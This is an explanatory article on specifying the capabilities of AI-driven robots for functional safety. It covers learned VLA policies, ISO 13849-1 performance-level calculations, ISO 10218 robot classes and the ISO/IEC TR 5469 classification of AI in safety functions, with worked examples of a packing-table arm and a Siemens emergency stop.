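# Specifying and describing the capabilities of AI-driven robots for safety purposes

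## What a capability claim has to tell a safety engineer

A capability description states what a robot can do, under which conditions and how well. Manufacturers write these descriptions mainly for buyers, who want to know how much an arm lifts or how many parts a humanoid loads in an hour. Safety engineers use them to work out how the robot could injure someone and which protective devices have to prevent it. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems and protective devices working correctly. Its methods were developed for machines that repeat movements a person has programmed. Companies have begun to use robots whose movements come from a neural network trained on data, and these methods are harder to apply to them.

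In late 2026, humanoids do paid work in a few warehouses and factories, and nearly all of that work is moving containers or loading parts. Agility Robotics has its Digit robot working at the logistics company GXO and also has a contract at Toyota's Canadian plant, according to Entrepreneur en Español's *Los robots humanoides están por llegar al trabajo*. Leju Robotics' Kuavo works at the bearing maker ZhaoFeng, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investor's analysis, cites an industry estimate that the number of humanoids actually working is in the low thousands, and puts Agility's entire revenue for the first half of 2026 at $174,362. Larger fleets are still only planned, such as the up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids that GXO intends to take from Apptronik over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics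 & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

### From a taught program to a learned policy

A technician teaches a conventional industrial arm its motion by guiding it through a series of positions. The controller stores these positions, and the arm repeats the path at the stored speeds. A sensor may shift the path a little or select one of several stored branches, but somebody wrote each branch and can list them all. A safety engineer can watch the whole motion before anyone works beside the arm.

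A learned policy has no stored path. It is a control program, usually a neural network, that engineers obtain by training on data and that turns sensor readings, and often an instruction, into robot movements. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, write a policy as

$$a_{t:t+H-1} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, g)$$

where $h_t$ is the history of observations up to time $t$, $g$ is the task, $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training has set, and $a$ is the sequence of the next $H$ actions. The sign $\sim$ means that the policy draws this sequence from a probability distribution. Some policies can therefore produce different movements from the same images and the same instruction, though others always return the same output.

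A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot actions. A network already trained on pictures and text encodes the images, the instruction and, in some models, the joint positions into one numerical representation. A further stage turns that representation into an action chunk, a short series of commands. A common command has seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing it. The early VLAs RT-2 and OpenVLA generate these numbers as tokens, one after another, as a language model generates text. π0 uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and shifts them in several small steps, each in a direction the network computes, until they form a usable chunk. An ordinary controller then converts the commands into motor signals.

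The robot can execute only the first $K$ of the $H$ actions in a chunk, for instance three out of five, before it takes new images and computes again. A larger $K$ saves computing time, but the last movements are then based on older images of the scene. If a worker leans over the table just after the camera has taken its image, the robot does not adjust the rest of the chunk for the worker.

The main change for the safety engineer is that nobody can determine the robot's path from the program in advance, because the path depends on what is in front of the camera and on what somebody types. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes how a vision-language-action (VLA) model that misreads an instruction, or reacts to an object that is not there, could move the robot's arm into a worker's space. It concludes that a VLA should never control an industrial robot without certified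 stops and limits.

### Hazards, risks and limits

The vocabulary for describing how machines injure people comes from ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine safety. The 2010 edition stays in force until the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes its revision. In a draft of that revision, ISO (2025) defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". A moving robot arm and a blade in its gripper are both hazards. A hazardous situation arises when a person is near enough for the hazard to reach them, and harm is the injury. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) applies the same sequence of hazard, hazardous situation and harm to robots that take commands from a language model. A later draft went to ballot in July 2026, and the preview in Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) has the same definitions.

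Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much time people spend near the hazard, how likely a dangerous event is, and how well people can get out of the way. A robot arm that swings crates inside a fenced area poses less risk if a technician enters twice a year than if a packer works beside it all day. Slowing the arm lowers the risk to the packer, who then has more time to step back.

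In a risk assessment, the engineer determines the limits of the machine, identifies the hazards within those limits, estimates the risk of each and judges whether it needs reducing. A capability description matters most in the first step, because the limits come from it: who uses the robot (trained operators, visitors, children), how far it moves, what materials it handles, and in what light and on what floor it works. ISO's draft adds limits on the use of AI, such as the type of data used to train the system. For a robot with a learned policy, describing these limits largely means stating an operating domain, the set of places, objects, people and conditions in which the manufacturer claims that a capability holds. If the operating domain is vague, the engineer has no definite list of objects and situations to check for hazards.

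A record without accidents does not fill that gap. The same draft warns against taking such a record as a sign of low risk, and the warning is relevant to robots with short histories. City News Service reported that the Kuavo humanoids at ZhaoFeng had accumulated around 1,000 hours of running time after a year.

### Safety functions, demands and safe states

If the assessment shows too much risk, the designer first tries to remove the hazard, for example with a lighter arm or rounded edges. The designer then adds guards and protective devices, and finally written warnings. Many protective devices work through a safety function, such as a protective stop or a speed limit. ISO defines a safety function as one whose failure would immediately raise the risk of harm. Taken literally, this definition could also cover a function that belongs to the robot's ordinary work, such as its grip on a heavy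 load above someone's feet. The EU's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has a slightly narrower definition, tied to protective measures designed to eliminate or reduce a risk.

Ding, Cui and colleagues built a worked example at Siemens for *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). A Unitree G1 humanoid carries a small cube between two stations in a cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anything crossing it, covers the one open side. When somebody breaks a beam or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a stop command by radio. The robot must then come to a balanced standstill and stay still until an operator resets the system by hand.

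The broken beam is a demand, an event that requires a safety function to act. A robot that moves too fast near a person also places a demand on the speed limit. A protective stop does nothing between demands. Teaching material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) contrasts such functions with continuous-mode functions, which take an active part in control, so that a dangerous failure leads to a hazardous event almost at once. A light curtain beside a busy aisle may face several demands an hour. An arm's speed limiter that intervenes in every movement is closer to continuous mode.

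A walking humanoid's safe state, the condition its safety function puts it in when it detects a hazard, is a balanced standstill. Cutting the power is usually enough to make a fixed arm safe, but a walking humanoid without power falls over, possibly onto the person who triggered the stop. Its safe state therefore depends on a balance controller that keeps running. Ding and colleagues conclude that functional safety, rather than capability, is the barrier to using humanoids near people. This is persuasive for a cell in which the robot carries a one-inch cube, but capability is also a barrier in homes, where success rates are still far lower.

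### Failures that wear out and failures that are built in

Safety functions can fail, so a protective system has only a certain probability of working when a demand comes. The ILO Encyclopaedia gives the example of a design that tolerates a broken output card but not a broken input card. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, describes how standards divide the causes of failure into two kinds.

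A random hardware failure comes from wear or chance physical causes. For example, the contacts of the switch that cuts power to an arm may weld together after many thousands of operations. No one can predict when this will happen, but a manufacturer can test many switches and state a failure rate. A systematic failure comes from the specification, design, software or training, and it recurs whenever its conditions recur. If an engineer uses too low a figure for a robot's stopping distance and places the light curtain too close, the robot will stop too late for every person who walks in quickly enough, even if all its parts are new. Either kind of failure may stay hidden until a test or a real demand reveals it.

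Errors of a learned policy are mostly systematic. Suppose half of the human demonstrators steered an arm to the left of a post and half to the right. Gao and colleagues explain that training which minimises the squared distance to all demonstrations favours the average of conflicting ones, and here the average path runs into the post. Replacing the hardware would not help, because nothing has worn out. Among the causes of malfunction in ISO's draft, design errors describe this collision better than "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI, because a policy can produce it with parameters that never change after training.

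*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) rejects treating a policy's error rate like the failure rate of a switch, even though the errors are scattered and look random. It calls measuring the safety of software through random failures technically infeasible. That is a strong claim, since anyone can count how often a robot drops a part, but the count applies only to the scenes in which it was made. City News Service reports that success rates above 95 percent were feasible in the laboratory for robots like those at ZhaoFeng, but oil stains, moving people and changing light on the factory floor meant that engineers had to keep refining the training data to hold the rate above 98 percent.

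### Capability, permission and reliability

People use the word "capability" for what a robot can do, what it is permitted to do, and how reliably its protective functions work. A safety engineer needs to know all three, and the information comes from different sources.

A robot's capabilities have to be measured against a criterion. Gao and colleagues use the example of a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it away. The gripper may close without grasping the cup, and the robot may perform the washing motion perfectly and still leave the cup dirty. A buyer wants to know the minimum the robot will do, while a safety engineer wants to know the maximum it could do. An arm strong enough to lift a full crate can also push a person against a wall, and a policy that can pick up unfamiliar objects may pick up ones that nobody wanted it to touch.

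Permission comes from the manufacturer and the law. ISO defines intended use as use in accordance with the information that comes with the machine, and the EU regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for instructions on "intended and proper use". A manufacturer may permit less than the robot can do, for instance handling cardboard boxes but not glass. The prohibition does not remove a learned policy's ability, so the arm will still try to grasp a glass bottle if somebody asks for it. The risk assessment therefore has to include reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the designer cannot substitute a prohibition in the manual for a safeguard. Permission can also lapse. Under the EU definition, a digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee is a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk and so makes certain further protective measures necessary. A customer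 who retrains a policy for a new task may be making such a modification.

Reliability here refers only to the protective functions. ISO 13849-1 grades it with a performance level (PL) from a to e, where e is the highest. BSI (2023), the British standards body, describes the PL as a grade for the ability of safety-related control parts to perform a safety function under foreseeable conditions. IEC 61508 and IEC 62061 use a parallel grade, the safety integrity level (SIL). ISO (2023) does not specify which safety functions a given machine needs or which level each must reach. The risk assessment or a standard for the type of machine determines both. For example, the 2025 robot standard ISO 10218-1 requires PL d and SIL 2 for its Class II robots, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026).

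A "performance level" (PL) describes a safety function, such as a stop function, rather than how well the robot does its job. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, reported in September 2026 that its robots completed 56 percent of trials with household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, against 9 percent for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, notes that a trial counted only if the robot finished the whole task. This large gain in task performance would not by itself change the performance level of any stop function on the robot. An engineer could also raise a stop function from PL c to PL d by adding a second, independent circuit, without improving the robot's task performance.

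### A knife on the table

A supplier might claim that its VLA-controlled warehouse arm clears mixed objects from a packing table with 98 percent success. A worker types "clear the table" when a knife is lying between the boxes and the rolls of tape. The arm picks up the knife and drops it into the bin with everything else, which counts as a success under the supplier's test protocol. The claim is useful to the buyer and true about task success.

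The 98 percent figure is of little use to the safety engineer, who cannot tell from it whether the trials included blades, whether the gripper takes a knife by the handle, how fast the arm then moves, or how close the blade passes to the packer on the other side. The engineer also cannot tell what happened in the remaining 2 percent, in which the arm may have left a roll of tape behind or thrown something off the table. If the instructions for use do not permit sharp objects, some other measure still has to keep knives off the table or out of the gripper.

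Wording filters would not catch the problem either. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an instruction without any harmful language can lead to a hazardous physical action, and "clear the table" is such an instruction. The usual design rules help only in part. ISO's draft requires that accessible parts of a machine have no sharp edges likely to cause injury, so far as their purpose allows, but the arm's designer can round off only the arm, not the knife. Once the gripper closes on the knife, the knife moves with the arm, and a force limit chosen for contact with a blunt gripper no longer fits, because a blade concentrates the same force on a far smaller area of skin.

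Finally, the engineer needs to know which device detects the packer's hand and triggers the stop, what performance level (PL) the whole chain from that device to the motors reaches, and whether the gripper holds or lets go when the power fails. Even a PL e stop that works perfectly may halt the arm with the blade still in the gripper, pointing at whoever reached in, so the engineer also has to decide whether a motionless arm is safe.

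## How a safety function earns a performance level

A light curtain beside the packing table protects the packer only if the input that reads the beams, the controller that determines when to stop the arm, and the switch that cuts the power all work. Machine builders grade this chain of devices using ISO 13849-1, *Safety of machinery*, whose current edition dates from 2023. The designer derives a required performance level (PLr) from the risk, builds the safety function, and works out the performance level (PL) it achieves. The function passes if its PL is at least as high as the PLr.

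The method covers functions that act continuously or are demanded more than once a year. Designers use IEC 61508 for functions demanded less often. The method does not exclude mobile machines, but ISO based most of the examples on stationary factory machines and did not consider whether mobile machines have requirements of their own.

### The required level

The designer first specifies what the function has to do. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists the details that this specification now needs. For the packing table, the triggering event is a hand breaking a beam, and the required reaction is the arm stopping. The designer also states how long the reaction may take, how often the function will be triggered, in which operating modes it is active, what happens if the power fails, and what has to happen before the arm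 may restart. If two safety functions could trigger conflicting reactions, the specification must give one priority. The designer must also give workers as little reason as possible to defeat the function, since they will soon bypass a light curtain that stops the line whenever a sleeve brushes past it.

The required level then depends on three factors. *EN ISO 13849-1*, a guide by the safety equipment maker Pilz, lists them as the severity of the injury, the frequency of exposure and the possibility of avoiding the harm. Each factor has two possible ratings, so there are eight combinations.

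| Injury | Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom or short | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Seldom or short | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

A packer who works all day beside an arm that may hold a knife is frequently exposed to a risk of serious injury. The arm's stop function needs PL d if the packer can usually get out of the way and PL e otherwise. For a technician who enters the cell twice a year, it needs PL c or d.

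The third answer is often the hardest to justify, and the 2023 edition gives more guidance on it. According to DGUV, avoiding the hazard is "scarcely possible" if the hazardous situation arises too fast, there is no room to escape, or the person cannot perceive the hazard. Unskilled users and complicated operation count only in combination with other unfavourable factors. When a learned policy controls the arm, nobody knows the arm's path in advance, so an engineer has less reason to assume that people will anticipate the movement.

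The designer may lower the required level by one step if a hazardous event is improbable. Under the 2023 edition, the designer must assume that the event will happen unless they document a justification for assuming otherwise. A high task success rate would be a weak justification, but the edition no longer contains a method for estimating the probability.

ISO acknowledges that any method of estimating risk gives varying results because the criteria are subjective. Two competent engineers can differ by one level when they assess the same robot cell. For many kinds of machine, a committee has therefore set the levels in a type-C standard, which covers one type of machine and takes precedence over the general method.

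### The achieved level

Four hardware properties determine how often the function will fail dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves it unable to act.

The first factor is the category, which describes the structure. In Category B, a single channel runs from sensor to switch, and one fault can disable the function. Category 1 has the same structure but uses well-tried components, such as a switch with a long record in similar use. The 2023 edition does not allow complex components in Category 1. Category 2 adds automatic tests to the single channel. In Category 3, no single fault disables the function, usually because there are two channels, but several undetected faults together may disable it. In Category 4, the function must also withstand an accumulation of undetected faults.

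Category 2 tests must run at least 100 times as often as demands occur, or else at the moment of the demand and fast enough to prevent the hazard. If people break a light curtain every three minutes, the first option requires the controller to test the channel at least every 1.8 seconds. The tests must detect at least 60 percent of faults in each part of the channel. The test equipment's mean time to dangerous failure must be more than half that of the channel it tests.

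That mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) is the second property. For electronic parts, the manufacturer normally supplies a failure rate. Contactors, the heavy switches that cut power to motors, wear out with use, so their manufacturer states a number of cycles instead. The figure B10D is the number of cycles after which 10 percent of the components have failed dangerously. With $n_{op}$ operations a year,

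$$\text{MTTF}_D = \frac{B_{10D}}{0.1 \times n_{op}}$$

Suppose a contactor has a B10D of two million cycles and a protective stop opens it 20 times an hour, 16 hours a day, 240 days a year. That makes 76,800 operations a year and an MTTFD of about 260 years, but the contactor will not last that long. On average, 10 percent of such contactors will have failed dangerously after 2,000,000 / 76,800, or about 26 years. The owner has to replace it by then to keep the performance level.

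Some manufacturers state only B10, which counts all failures. The designer then divides B10 by the share of failures that are dangerous, assuming 50 percent if the share is unknown. If 20 percent of a contactor's failures are dangerous, a B10 of one million gives a B10D of five million, which raises the MTTFD to about 650 years. The contactor is still due for replacement after 26 years, because the 2023 edition does not allow a low share of dangerous failures to extend that time.

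Diagnostic coverage (DC), the third property, is the fraction of dangerous failures that the system detects. For example, a controller can read a small auxiliary contact on each contactor to check whether the main contacts opened. This check reveals a welded contact only when the controller tries to open the contactor, so the coverage depends on how often it does so. DGUV reports that for some monitoring methods, a designer may claim 99 percent coverage only if the test occurs at least once a month, and must assume zero if it occurs less than once a year. An emergency stop that nobody presses may therefore have much lower coverage than one would expect from its circuit diagram.

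The fourth property is resistance to common-cause failures, in which one event disables both channels. For example, a voltage surge can disable two contactors in the same cabinet, and the second then adds no protection. The designer awards points for measures against these failures, such as separate wiring, different technologies and surge protection, and the total must be at least 65 out of 100.

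A bar chart in the standard combines the category, the MTTFD and the diagnostic coverage into a performance level. The simplest case shows what lies behind it. The dangerous failure rate of an untested single channel is the inverse of its MTTFD in hours. The simplified method caps the MTTFD of such a channel at 100 years, which gives

$$\frac{1}{100 \times 8760\ \text{h}} \approx 1.14 \times 10^{-6}\ \text{per hour}$$

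This is PL c, the highest level a Category 1 channel can reach, however good its components are. Reaching PL d or e requires tests or a second channel.

### The bands, and the correspondence with SIL

Each performance level corresponds to a range of PFHD, the probability per hour that the safety function fails dangerously. The 2023 edition renames PFHD the average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour and shortens the symbol to PFH, with no technical change. A manufacturer may use IEC 62061 and its safety integrity levels (SIL) instead. The table converts the PFHD into an average time between dangerous failures for a machine that runs continuously.

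| PL | PFHD per hour | Average time between dangerous failures | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

IEC 61508 also has a SIL 4, which ISO 13849-1 does not use. A function with a PFHD below 10⁻⁸ is still PL e, the highest performance level.

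These intervals look long for one machine but less so for a fleet. Suppose a warehouse company runs 1,000 robots for 4,000 hours a year each, and the protective stop on each has a PFHD of 5 × 10⁻⁷, in the middle of PL d. The company should expect two dangerous failures of that stop a year across the fleet. A failure can injure someone only if the stop is needed before a test or a technician finds the fault, but in a busy aisle it may be needed within minutes.

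### A worked example: the Siemens emergency stop

Siemens has published a calculation for an emergency stop built around its S7-1500 safety controller, and Ding and colleagues reproduce the figures. The safety function has three subsystems. Detection consists of the emergency-stop button, which is connected to the controller by two channels. The input module compares the two signals and so detects at least 99 percent of dangerous faults. Evaluation consists of the input module, the processor and the output module. Reaction consists of two contactors, either of which can cut the power alone.

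Suppose the contacts of one contactor have welded together when somebody presses the button. The other contactor still opens and stops the machine. The monitoring then detects that the first contactor has not opened, so the fault does not go undetected until a second one occurs. The controller can prevent a restart until a technician replaces the welded contactor. All three subsystems reach PL e.

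| Subsystem | PFHD under ISO 13849-1 | PFHD under IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The stop fails if any subsystem fails, so the engineer adds the three values:

$$9.06 \times 10^{-10} + 5.00 \times 10^{-9} + 1.45 \times 10^{-9} \approx 7.35 \times 10^{-9}\ \text{per hour}$$

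That is one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous operation, which corresponds to PL e. The evaluation electronics account for about two thirds of the total (2 × 10⁻⁹ for the processor with its safety communication, 1 × 10⁻⁹ for the input module and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the output module), so better contactors would hardly change the result.

The two standards give considerably different PFHD values for the same hardware. Under IEC 62061, the value is five times higher for the contactors and almost eight times lower for the button. These values are estimates that depend on conventions, such as the IEC calculation's assumption that 10 percent of dangerous failures affect both channels at once, so the second digit of a PFHD means little. Both methods still give the top grade, PL e or SIL 3, because each grade covers a wide range of PFHD values.

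The values also apply only to these particular components. Ding and colleagues use them to illustrate the method, and note that their own humanoid cell needs a new calculation and has no certifiable equivalent of the two contactors. Functions with the same name can also have different levels. Siemens, in a manual for its safety relays, describes one emergency-stop shutdown for PL c or SIL 1 and another for PL e or SIL 3.

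If a supplier states a subsystem's performance level but not its PFHD, the engineer looks up the combined level in a table, using the lowest level in the chain and the number of subsystems that have it. A chain with a single PL b subsystem can reach only PL b, however high the others are. *Understanding the new ISO 13849-1 for machinery testing*, a leaflet from the testing company TÜV Rheinland, warns against describing a complete chain by its category, because a "Category 4 stop" may have one Category 4 subsystem and two weaker ones.

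### Software and other systematic causes

This arithmetic does not cover systematic failures, such as a program with two inputs swapped. The standard therefore also sets requirements at each level for specifying, writing and checking the safety function. A chain with a PFHD of 5 × 10⁻⁹ does not reach PL e if its software meets only the requirements for PL c.

Programmers follow a V-model. They work down from the specification through the design to the code, then back up through tests that check each stage of the design. They can use a shorter version when they only connect ready-made, validated function blocks in a restricted language, as they typically do to link a light curtain to a stop. Software embedded in a device usually needs a general programming language and the full process.

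The required measures become stricter in four steps: PL a and b, PL c, PL d, and PL e. A designer may use the measures from one step lower for software that only tests the main channel in Category 2, or for software in two channels of different design, where the same mistake is unlikely to occur in both. The 2023 edition also requires a functional safety plan, which names the people responsible for each activity from specification to later modification.

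A safety function's settings also need control. A robot's speed limit is often a number that an authorised person enters with a special tool, and a mistyped digit can make a PL d function useless. The standard has rules for entering and documenting such numbers by hand, but DGUV notes that these rules do not cover automated parameterisation. A program that set the speed limit from the camera image would therefore fall outside them.

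Electromagnetic interference can also make electronics fail even when no part is worn. For PL a and b, ordinary industrial immunity is enough. For higher levels, the designer can test the system against stricter limits or collect points for measures such as shielding and filters. A two-channel system needs 280 points. The points route extends to PL e only if the system meets Category 4.

Finally, someone validates the result by analysis and by at least a functional test of every safety function. According to TÜV Rheinland, this person should not have designed the system. Designers may also use artificial intelligence in the safety-related parts, according to the leaflet, although the standard has no additional requirements for it. The measures for ordinary software are designed for code that a person can compare with a specification written by a person, but little in a neural network's weights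 can be compared in this way.

### Two classes of robot

ISO 10218 is the type-C standard for industrial robots. ISO published new editions of both parts in February 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot as a partly completed machine, meaning the arm and its controller without a gripper. Part 2 covers the application, in which an integrator adds the gripper, the workpieces and the safeguards. Both parts apply only to workplaces where the operators are working adults and the public is not allowed in, so neither covers a robot that tidies a home.

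The 2011 editions required PL d with Category 3 for practically every safety function, whether the robot was a welding arm the size of a car or a desktop arm. Part 1 now distinguishes two classes. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, who work at Italy's workplace insurance institute and used the final draft, give three criteria for Class I, all of which the robot must meet:

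- The moving parts of the arm have a mass of no more than 10 kg.
- The tool centre point, a reference point on the tool, can reach no more than 250 mm/s.
- The arm can exert no more than 50 N.

Every other industrial robot is in Class II. If the base moves, its mass counts too, so most mobile manipulators are in Class II however light their arms are. The 250 mm/s limit equals the reduced speed that operators of Class II robots use when they work close to the arm. The 50 N limit refers to the clamping force in a standard test. Ferraro and colleagues trace it to experiments at the University of Mainz, where it was below the onset of pain for every body area studied. They also found that the draft gives the minimum area over which the force is spread as 0.5 cm² in one place and 1 cm² in another.

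The criteria apply to what the arm can physically do without any limit from its control or safety functions, so a strong arm that software restricts to 50 N remains in Class II. The class is therefore one of the few facts about a robot that stay valid when its owner installs a new learned policy. Only a hardware change can move the robot into the other class, because a new policy may change which objects the robot handles, which paths it takes and whether it moves at more dangerous moments, but it cannot make the motors stronger or the arm heavier.

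The class does not cover what the robot holds. A force of 50 N over 0.5 cm² produces a pressure of 100 N/cm², which Ferraro and colleagues also place below the onset of pain. A knife edge 0.1 mm wide that touches the skin along 1 cm has a contact area of 0.01 cm², so the same force produces 5,000 N/cm². The integrator has to deal with that hazard under Part 2.

### Levels for each robot function

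Safety functions on a Class I robot need at least PL b or SIL 1, which a single channel without monitoring can reach. For Class II, the manufacturer can still use the old combination of PL d and Category 3, or SIL 2 with hardware that tolerates one fault over a mission time of at least 20 years. The new alternative requires no particular category, but the function must reach PL d or SIL 2 with a PFHD below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is less than half the upper limit of PL d.

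In *KEBA's The new robotics standard ISO 10218 (2024)*, an interview about the draft, a product manager at KEBA, which makes robot controllers, asks whether single-channel safety systems will now appear in robotics. The new option permits them if the channel tests itself as Category 2 requires. A low PFHD can make up for the missing second channel in the calculation, but it gives no protection between a fault and the next test, when a two-channel system would still stop the arm.

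An annex to Part 1 lists safety functions, including the emergency stop, the protective stop, speed limit monitoring, the monitored standstill, limits on stopping time and distance, and an enabling function, which lets the arm move only while the operator holds a switch in its middle position. The normal stop is new. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the ISO robotics committee, explains that it halts the robot without dropping the load, for example at the end of a shift, and should keep operators from misusing the emergency stop for this.

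Part 2 has a longer list for complete applications, with a default level for each function. The protective stop, the enabling function and the reduced-speed limit default to PL d or SIL 2, while the emergency stop defaults to only PL c or SIL 1. The lower level makes sense because the emergency stop is an additional measure for when something has already gone wrong, whereas people rely on the protective stop every time they approach the arm. The Siemens emergency stop, at PL e, is two levels above this default. A designer may depart from a default but must then carry out and document a more comprehensive risk assessment.

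The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave these standards legal weight in Europe on 7 September 2026 by adding both parts, together with an amendment to IEC 62061, to the list of harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive. Authorities must presume that a robot built to a harmonised standard meets the legal safety requirements that the standard covers. The decision leaves the 2011 editions on the list, so a manufacturer can rely on either version until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive and the whole list lapses. A draft request from the Commission to the standards bodies keeps the same mechanism under the regulation, so the robot standards will need a new listing.

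### One function at a time

A performance level applies to a single safety function. The arm at the packing table might have an emergency stop with PL c, a protective stop with PL d and no rated function that prevents it from picking up a knife. A brochure that advertises a "PL d robot" doesn't specify which of the robot's functions reaches PL d. Similarly, the new ISO standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application can be collaborative.

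Ferraro and colleagues show how this affects an integrator who buys a Class I robot. If stopping safely requires both the robot's protective stop, which has PL b, and the gripper's, which has PL c, the two form one function in series. Without known PFHD values, that function reaches PL b at most. A separate gripper function that holds the load can have PL d even if the robot's stop has only PL b, because neither depends on the other. A PL b stop is too weak for the packer beside the knife, who needs PL d or e, so the integrator has to add an external stop or obtain an arm with better diagnostics or a second channel.

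Replacing a learned policy that is not part of the stop chain does not change the circuit, but it can change the assumptions behind the calculation. Suppose a new policy reaches across the table more often, so the protective stop opens its contactors 40 times an hour instead of 20. The MTTFD of each contactor falls from 260 to 130 years, still above the 100-year cap for an ordinary channel. However, the contactors are now due for replacement after 13 years instead of 26, short of the 20-year mission time designers commonly assume. In a Category 2 system, the tests would also have to run twice as often.

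The new policy may also raise the required level if the arm now moves so fast or so close that the packer can no longer avoid it. The stop then needs PL e, but its wiring is unchanged and it still achieves only PL d.

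## How safety standards and EU law classify AI in a safety function

ISO 13849-1 has no extra requirements for AI, so it gives little help to a designer who wants to use a neural network to detect hands at the packing table. In 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) has the same text. A technical report contains information rather than requirements, so a manufacturer cannot claim compliance with it as with a standard. TR 5469 notes that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid its use.

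TR 5469 classifies AI by usage level, which describes what the AI does in relation to the safety function, and by technology class, which describes how far existing safety methods can cover the AI.

### Usage levels and technology classes

Levels A1 and A2 cover AI inside the safety-related system. The AI is at A1 if it can make the safety function's decisions automatically, such as when to stop a robot arm, and at A2 if it cannot, as with a network that only checks whether a safety camera has a dirty lens.

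Levels B1 and B2 are for AI that engineers use only during development. They again differ in whether the resulting function can involve automated decisions. A language model that writes the stop program for a safety controller would probably be at B1, while one that only looks for gaps in the test plan would probably be at B2.

At Level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety function has to act. At Level D, the AI has no effect on the safety function, because the designer has separated the two and controls the AI's behaviour. One method is a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer from which the AI cannot reach the safety software.

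A component belongs to Class I if its developers can build and review it under existing functional-safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but the developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, no known methods can achieve that reduction.

One network can contain components from several classes. TR 5469 gives the example of a neural network whose software libraries belong to Class I, because engineers can review them like any other code, while the trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III. A learned model can also reach Class I if people can understand its parameters. If training produced a simple formula linking a load's weight to the arm's stopping distance, an engineer could check it against the physics and then treat it as ordinary engineering knowledge. Engineers can't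 check the millions or billions of parameters in a VLA this way.

| Level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, can decide | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| A2 | In the safety system, cannot decide | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
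| B1 | Development only, resulting function can decide | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| B2 | Development only, no automated decisions | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| C | Indirect effect on the safety function | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
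| D | No effect on the safety function | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The AI must finish learning before it goes into use, except at Level D, where it may keep learning. Continued learning is a problem for a safety function because the AI's behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers tested. Another passage in the report is less strict and calls only for very careful consideration before using a system that keeps learning at Levels A to C. ISO and IEC also label the whole table an example, and its entry for Class III describes the methods known at the time of publication, so new methods could move a network from Class III to Class II without any change to the network itself.

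### One network in three roles

Suppose the supplier of the packing arm trains a single network that can output gripper movements, a signal that a person is near, and a stop command. The network's usage level depends on which of these outputs the integrator connects and what other protection is in place.

If the network only chooses grasps, and a light curtain with its own safety controller stops the arm, the network is at Level C. It isn't part of the stop function, but its choices affect how often the packer's hand and the arm get in each other's way. A designer might aim for Level D by putting the arm behind a fence with a door switch that cuts the power, so that only a technician opening the door triggers the stop. But the technician will open the door more often if the network drops a lot of parts, so the network still affects how often the stop is triggered. On a strict reading, then,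 almost no policy that moves a robot can meet Level D.

On this strict reading, the table has no adequate methods for a Class III network even at Level C, behind a light curtain that works well. This is odd, because TR 5469 itself suggests moving hard-to-test AI to Level C by redesigning the system so that the AI no longer influences the risk. It is more sensible to design the stop for the highest speed the arm can physically reach and for a demand rate that no policy could exceed. The network can then change how often the stop acts without making the stop inadequate.

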